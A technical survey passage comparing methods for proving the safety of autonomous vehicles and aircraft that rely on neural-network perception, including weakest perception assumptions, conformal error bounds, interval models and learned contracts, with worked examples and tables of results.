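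In her 2023 talk, Pasareanu listed a related idea as one possible answer to the worry that a dataset may not be representative: leave the perception probabilities as parameters, and generate them from the analysis of the closed loop instead of taking them from a confusion matrix. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, carried out a version of the idea with a simulator. They describe perception by a few performance figures η, such as noise levels, and look for the whole set

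I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ},

where γ is the acceptable probability of failure.

Katz and colleagues' small example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep within 45 degrees of upright. The two performance figures are the standard deviations of the errors in angle and angular velocity, and the failure probability must be below γ, which is 0.1. The direct method simulates each combination on a 21-by-21 grid 10,000 times, for a total of 4.4 million runs. Katz and colleagues avoid most of these runs by sharing results between neighbouring combinations, so that ten successful runs at one also count as a few successes at the next. The program accepts a combination once it is 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below γ. With the same amount of sharing everywhere, it had found most of the safe set after 500 runs but had wrongly accepted two combinations after 2,000. Sharing can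 mislead where the failure probability changes quickly, so the final version learns from the data how far to share at each point.

Their larger example sets requirements for a camera that must spot other aircraft, with γ set to 0.3 per encounter. The requirements cover the width of the field of view and two numbers that describe how the chance of detection falls with distance. The resulting set shows a designer how much weaker detection can be if the field of view is wider. But such a requirement is only as reliable as the error model behind it. The pendulum example assumes normally distributed errors with zero mean, so a network with a steady bias could match the permitted standard deviations and still let the pendulum fall.

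### Bright and dark taxiways

A single matrix for all conditions has the same weakness as the average rate in the fog example. The network classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright TaxiNet images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. The scenario-based method therefore uses a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps.

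They reduce each scenario to a vector b, which lists the probability of failure from every possible starting state, and a matrix A, which describes where the runs that don't fail end up. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the risk is x·b. The condition x·b ≤ ε is the weakest precondition for a risk of at most ε. This precondition restricts where the aircraft may start and treats the network as fixed, whereas the weakest assumption restricts the network.

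These are the worst-case risks over two scenarios in a row. "Pooled" means one matrix for all images, with bright and dark images mixed at random at every step.

| Lighting | Start centred and straight with at least 90% probability | Start on the far right with at least 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
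| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The 31 per cent figure pools bright and dark days, so it does not describe either one. It is also well below the 59 per cent that the earlier TaxiNet chain gives for 40 steps, probably because the scenario-based method counts distance and heading errors jointly.

The number and order of bright and dark stretches are often unknown in advance. In that case, the method is to look for a precondition that holds again after each stretch. Suppose every starting distribution with x·b ≤ ε leads to a distribution over the surviving runs that also satisfies x·b ≤ ε. Then each stretch adds a risk of at most ε, and the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. This is the single-rate formula with a 20-step stretch as the unit, and the chain already accounts for recoveries within each stretch.

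A small example has two states with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. From the first state, the vehicle stays there with probability 0.6 and moves to the second with 0.2. From the second, it stays with probability 0.7 and moves to the first with 0.2. If it starts in the first state with probability y, the risk is 0.1 + 0.1y, and a surviving vehicle ends in the first state with probability

(0.2 + 0.4y) / (0.9 − 0.1y).

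For ε = 0.15, the precondition is y ≤ 0.5. The largest permitted y leads to 0.47, so the condition still holds afterwards. For ε = 0.14, the precondition is y ≤ 0.4, but a permitted y can lead to 0.42, which exceeds the limit, so the check fails. With more states, the solver Z3 searches for a starting distribution that breaks the condition. If there is one, the engineer tries a larger ε.

For bright stretches of taxiway, ε = 0.01 passes the check, so ten stretches have a risk of at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the researchers obtained a result with ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52 per cent for two stretches and 84 per cent for five. These bounds are useless as a safety guarantee, but a designer can conclude from them that this network should not be used for taxiing in the dark. The researchers also applied the method to a model racing car. Straight track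 never caused a failure from suitable starting positions. The smallest workable ε was 0.13 with right turns included, and 0.74 with left turns included as well. The researchers warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because their models are coarse.

### Allowing for uncertain rates

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so that entry is zero, although the zero-failure rule allows a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the calculation was too slow to go beyond a horizon setting of N = 4 within two hours. They also had to leave out the transitions that never occurred in the data.

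Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the uncertainty into the model itself. Their transition probabilities may take any value within an interval, and the model checker reports the lowest probability of safety that any choice of values allows. For a detector that watches for an obstacle, they build the intervals in three steps:

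1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, strict enough that all the intervals hold together. With 20 bins and 95 per cent confidence overall, each needs 99.75 per cent.
3. Widen each interval by the amount that a fitted logistic curve changes within the bin.

The third step is needed because the second only covers the average rate in a bin. In a synthetic test, the true detection rate was 62 per cent at 30 metres and 38 per cent at 40. The interval for a bin covering this range needs an extra 24 percentage points on either side, while a bin half as wide with the same midpoint needs 12. But narrower bins contain fewer images, so their Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider.

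Cleaveland and colleagues tried this on emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11. In 500 runs that began 50 metres from a parked car at 20 metres per second, the braking car crashed 330 times. For every bin width, the computed range for the probability of safety contained the observed safety rate and its margin of error. A model that used plain detection frequencies instead of intervals never achieved this. Leaving out the third step worked only for small bins.

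They prove that the result is conservative with the chosen confidence if the widening is at least as large as the real variation within each bin. A logistic curve may not guarantee this for a real detector. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 181,000 detection results came from 500 approaches and frames from the same approach look alike.

Such intervals can also serve as a perception assumption about rates. If the model is safe enough for every value in the intervals, any network whose detection rates stay inside them is acceptable, and engineers can test a new network or environment against them. To build their guarantee this way, Peper and colleagues use model checking to show that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β if the true rates lie in the intervals. They then use labelled data from the new environment to obtain the probability,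 1 − γ, that the rates do lie there. They report the two numbers separately, so a change of weather lowers 1 − γ but doesn't change 1 − β.

### Training against costly errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues later raised the idea of penalising only unsafe estimates during training, but Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) had already tested a graded form of it in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*. They compute a risk function ρ(s, e), which measures the future cost of making the error e in state s, given the controller, the plant and a rough model of later errors. The parameter α controls how pessimistic the function is about those later errors. At α = 0 it averages over them, and at α = 1 it considers only the worst sequence, much as the safety game does.

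For a pendulum that leans 0.2 radians to one side, overstating the lean by 0.2 does little harm, because the controller still pushes the right way. Understating it by 0.2 makes the pendulum look upright, so the controller does nothing. An ordinary training loss penalizes the two errors equally. Corso and colleagues add the term λ·ρ(s, e), where ρ(s, e) is the risk of making error e in state s and λ sets the weight of risk against accuracy. With this change, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 out of 500 steps, compared with 234 before.

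They use the same function to choose training images. A state gets a high weight if the worst error there is much riskier than no error. States in which the pendulum will fall anyway get a low weight, since better perception can't help. With 50 training examples, the pendulum lasted 152 steps on average when the examples were spread evenly, and the full 500 in every trial when they were distributed according to the weights.

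The realistic test used a camera that detects other aircraft, in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near collision without an evasive manoeuvre. The highest weights went to moments with just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft. Choosing the training images by weight reduced near collisions by 33 per cent. The new loss alone helped only slightly, and the two together reduced near collisions by 37 per cent.

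Corso and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety, so the finished network still needs testing. The risk function also assumes that each error depends only on the current state, which excludes perception systems that filter their estimates over successive images, as a Kalman filter does.

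## Comparison with fitting error bounds from samples

The bottom-up approach fits an envelope to a trained network's recorded errors. A single envelope for all states is often too loose for a safety proof, so researchers now let it vary by state. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), for example, widens the bounds near the limits of the camera's field of view and tightens them elsewhere. The method Geng and colleagues published in December 2025 covers every step from recorded errors to a safety guarantee.

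### From recorded runs to a probability

They record complete runs of the finished system, with the true state and the estimate at every step, and then proceed as follows:

1. Divide the state space into regions, and give each region i a share αᵢ of the total permitted risk α.
2. For each region, note the largest error that each run made there.
3. Sort these N numbers and take the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − αᵢ), rounded up. This is the region's error bound ηᵢ.
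4. Compute, step by step, every state the plant could reach if the error may take any value up to ηᵢ whenever the plant is in region i.

In a new run, the error exceeds the bound of region i with probability at most αᵢ, so it exceeds some region's bound with probability at most α. The plant can leave the computed sets only after an error exceeds its bound. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Each run supplies only one number per region, so the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. But the new run must come from the same source as the recorded ones.

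On the four-metre cart track, suppose the error bound comes out as 2 metres when the cart is within 1 metre of the middle, and 1 metre when it is further out. The next offset is then at most 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7 metres if the cart starts in the middle region, and 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 metres if it starts in the outer one, so the cart stays on the track. With a bound of 2 metres everywhere, the proof fails because the sum at the edge is 2.2 metres, and the track extends only 2 metres from the middle.

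Using more regions requires a more conservative bound in each, because the regions share the permitted risk. With 1,500 runs and α = 5 per cent, the bound for a single region is the 1,426th smallest error. If seven regions share the risk equally and every run visits all of them, each region's bound is the 1,491st smallest error in that region. For a confidence of 99.9 per cent, each of the seven regions would need at least 6,999 runs to have a finite bound.

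Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. It searches for boundaries that give small error bounds, especially in regions the plant visits often and early in a run, since early errors have the longest time to grow. The choice does not depend on where the unsafe states are.

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures. The test used 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps each, with 500 for choosing the regions, 1,500 for setting the bounds and 2,000 for testing them. The comparison method lets the bound vary with time instead of state. The target was 95 per cent in every case.

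| Bounds | Width of the reachable sets, summed over all steps | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Varying with time (narrowest result) | 5.51 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using seven regions makes the reachable sets a fifth narrower than the time-based bounds do, but the calculation takes five times as long because it has to branch whenever a set straddles a boundary between regions.

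The gain was smaller for a model racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. With the state-based bounds, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based result, and the guaranteed distance from the wall was 21 centimetres instead of 20. The state-based bounds contained 97.5 per cent of the test runs, well above the target, so there may be room to tighten them further.

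### What each route needs, and what a change costs

Both methods need the controller and a model of the plant to compute the effects of a perception error. Fitting also needs the finished network and runs in which the true state is known. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which uses a conformal error bound in a barrier-function controller, states that calibration requires full state data and runs from the same closed loop as later runs. By contrast, Păsăreanu and colleagues could compute the TaxiNet assumption without a network or images.

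The routes also differ in what engineers have to repeat after a change.

| Change | Fitted bounds | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| New network | New runs, bounds and reachability analysis | Run the new network on the labelled images |
| New controller | New runs, bounds and reachability analysis | Recompute the assumption and check the stored estimates against it |
| New weather or lighting | New runs, bounds and reachability analysis | Collect and test new labelled images |

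A new controller makes the old runs unusable for fitting because it steers the plant through different states and so produces different errors. The top-down route only partly avoids this problem. The stored estimates remain valid for their images, but few of those images may come from the states that the new controller visits.

A change in lighting is a problem for both approaches. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, TaxiNet recognised one class correctly in 475 bright images and confused it with another particular class in 39. In dark images, it was right 125 times and made the same mistake 765 times. An error envelope fitted to the bright images would not hold in the dark. The weakest assumption would still be correct, since the aircraft moves the same way in any light, but the earlier evidence that the network satisfies it would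 no longer apply.

### What a failure means

If the proof fails for a fitted envelope, the engineer can't immediately tell whether the system is unsafe or the envelope includes errors that the network never makes. Geng and colleagues' bounds limit only the size of an error, so a network that overstates the cart's offset by up to 2 metres gets the same bound as one that understates it by the same amount. The second network is dangerous at the edge of the track, but the proof also fails for the first, which is safe everywhere on the track.

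The reachability calculation can also exaggerate the danger. The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the calculation must branch to cover both whenever the sign of the controller's input is uncertain. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. With at most 25 branches per step, they could guarantee a distance of only 9 centimetres from the wall. Raising the limit to 100 increased the guaranteed distance to 21 centimetres for the same car and error bounds, enough to meet a 15-centimetre requirement that the first calculation would have failed.

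An estimate outside the weakest assumption leaves no such doubt, because in the model it is a real danger. (Stricter substitutes, such as Hsieh and colleagues' safe balls, bring the doubt back.)

### What remains unproved

Fitting at 95 per cent confidence allows one run in twenty to leave the computed sets, and the theorem does not cover that run. Fitting also cannot show that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. The top-down proof has no such percentage, but it does not establish whether the network satisfies the assumption. Fitting gives a figure for a particular network, which the weakest assumption alone cannot.

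The top-down route can also count runs instead of images. Suppose engineers record 1,500 runs and every estimate in them satisfies the weakest assumption. By the zero-failure rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.2 per cent of similar runs contain a violation, however strongly the errors within a run depend on one another. They don't need to fit an envelope, because the plant and the controller already determine the set of allowed estimates.

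### A learner and a solver

Astorga and colleagues combine the two routes. The network's recorded outputs determine what their contract must include, and the invariant determines what it must exclude. They build the contract separately for each region of the state space:

1. Run the network on labelled images, and label each pair of true value and estimate as safe or unsafe for the invariant.
2. Let a learning algorithm build a decision tree that accepts every safe example and rejects every unsafe one.
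3. Let a solver search for any pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the unsafe examples and return to step 2. Otherwise the tree is the contract.

In the cart example, suppose the network has produced errors of −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 metres, all safe, and the tree may test only the error. With no unsafe examples, the first tree accepts everything. The solver finds that an estimate of 0 at the right-hand edge, an error of −2, lets the cart reach 2.2 metres. The learner places a limit halfway between the nearest safe and unsafe errors, at −1.05. The solver then finds the mirror-image case at the left-hand edge, an error of 2, and the learner adds a limit at 1.1. The third tree accepts errors between −1.05 and 1.1 metres, and the solver finds no counterexample.

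This contract is safe and covers the data, but it isn't the weakest. An error of 1.5 metres is harmless everywhere on the track, and the tree rejects it only because the network never came close to making it. A later network might make such errors and be just as safe, but it would still need a new contract.

Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images in 40 regions for the lane-keeping car and 7,733 images in 25 regions for the crop-row robot. They tried trees that could test only the errors in distance and angle, and trees that could also test the true and estimated values separately. The table gives the number of regions in which the loop found a contract.

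| System | Errors only | True and estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| Car, error must never grow | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Car, relaxed invariant | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Car, relaxed invariant, speed may vary | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Crop robot, relaxed invariant | 18 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In the second row, the more expressive trees did worse. They should be able to represent any contract that uses errors alone, so the search probably missed a suitable contract in the additional regions where they failed. A failed search is therefore as ambiguous as a failed proof with a fitted envelope.

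The trees were small, averaging one to eight paths depending on the setting. One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing back towards it. If the errors in distance and angle add up to less than 0.163 (in metres and radians), the contract requires only that the angle error stay below 0.132. Easy cases took a few seconds per region. The slowest setting for the car averaged 1,035 seconds and 31 rounds.

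The solver, Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returned pairs that the tree had already excluded. Astorga and colleagues used a second solver, Z3, to check the pairs Gurobi returned. If Z3 confirmed none of them, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, although they concede that this isn't strictly a proof.

### How well the contracts generalise

The contracts were tested on new images in simulated drives. A contract is right when it accepts a safe estimate or rejects an unsafe one, so a high score doesn't mean that the network is usually safe. The car's more expressive contracts had done well as runtime monitors with the relaxed invariant, but did much worse with the strict one. In regions where some training estimates were unsafe, they were right for only 54 per cent of estimates, while contracts on errors alone were right for 91 per cent. For the crop robot,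 the more expressive contracts were right for at least 99 per cent of estimates over 400 ten-second runs, in regions with and without unsafe training estimates.

Astorga and colleagues also compared their trees with the safe balls of Hsieh and colleagues, training both on one road and testing them on three. In regions where some training estimates were unsafe, the balls contained on average only 51 per cent of the safe estimates, while the trees contained all of them. The balls were right on 57 per cent of the test images from these regions, and the trees on about 96 per cent. However, the older ball method produced a result in all 40 regions and took 5 seconds for each, compared with more than 90 for the trees.

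### Is the most general contract out of reach?

Astorga and colleagues considered deriving the most general contract directly, without the network, but decided against it because the formula might be far too complicated for people to construct, even if their logic could express it.

The most general contract can be small when the model is finite-state. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed it for TaxiNet, and the version over estimates alone had only 301 states even on their finest grid. But their aircraft model has only three commands, a coarse grid and no gusts. The lane car has continuous steering and equations with sines and arctangents, and nobody has shown that its most general contract is small.

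But an engineer who only wants to test labelled images doesn't need a formula. For each pair of true value and estimate, a solver can determine whether the invariant still holds in every configuration with that true value. Astorga and colleagues do this when they label the training pairs in step 1, so they have already tested the network against the most general contract, one image at a time. The learned formula is still useful because it is quick to evaluate and people can read it. It also gives other tools a precise condition to use when searching for images that the network gets wrong.

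### Restricting the operating conditions

If a fitted envelope is too wide for a safety proof, engineers can also narrow the conditions under which the system may operate. Li and colleagues automate this in the study that identified a low sun as a danger to vision-based flight. They fit the envelope to data, using one regression to find a centre for each state and a second to find a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the network's estimates. The safety requirement is that a landing aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. To check this, the program computes every position the aircraft could reach with estimates from the envelope.

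If all these positions are inside the boxes, the search ends with a contract. If some are outside, the program splits the set of starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and fits a new envelope. If all of them are outside at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

Li and colleagues aimed for an envelope containing 90 per cent of estimates and used 40,000 samples. After 12 rounds, the program had found an irregularly shaped safe set of lighting conditions. It excluded some conditions with almost normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings, but it kept some darker ones in which the sun made up for the lack of light. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings within the safe set and failed in eight of the ten outside it.

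The proof covers only a network whose estimates always lie inside the envelope. In the 30 successful landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates lay outside it, an average of 14 per landing, so the proof probably applies to few of those landings, if any. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one sample. The problem is worse in Li and colleagues' second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its position estimates were so sensitive to fog and light that Li and colleagues set a target of only 70 per cent inside the envelope. The drone still completed all 20 simulated flights in the conditions that the program approved, and failed in 19 of 20 flights outside them.

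In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method from safety to stability. They want to show that an aircraft on its landing approach gets within 3.6 metres of the intended path and stays there. They use a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the desired behaviour and must keep falling until the aircraft is close enough. The envelope is again fitted to images. Stability requires the function to fall for every estimate in the envelope, and if it doesn't, the program narrows the operating conditions and refits the envelope. The program found workable conditions with simulated images and with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, in which the light and the amount of snow varied.

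Requirements that something must eventually happen may have no weakest assumption. The Lyapunov condition avoids this problem by requiring progress at a minimum rate at every moment. This is stricter than necessary, since a network could delay the aircraft's progress for a while and still bring it to the path.

### Choosing a route

Deriving the assumption first makes most sense when the network may still change, for example when a manufacturer is writing requirements for a supplier or expects to retrain the network every few months. The computation must also be feasible, which is more likely when the plant has few variables and the controller has few commands.

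Fitting suits a finished system operating in stable conditions, especially if runs with known true states are easy to collect and someone needs a probability for a whole run. It also works for plants too complex for deriving the weakest assumption, because the program only has to follow the effects of one given set of errors. The learner and solver are useful when the network already exists and engineers want a readable rule for judging individual estimates. If the operator can keep the vehicle on the ground in bad light, refining the conditions may take less work than improving the network.

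If a proof that uses fitted error bounds fails, the team can also check each estimate in its recorded runs against the error the controller tolerates in that state. If every estimate passes, the problem is probably in the envelope or the reachability calculation, and finer regions may be enough to fix it. If some fail, the team knows which images its network needs to get right.
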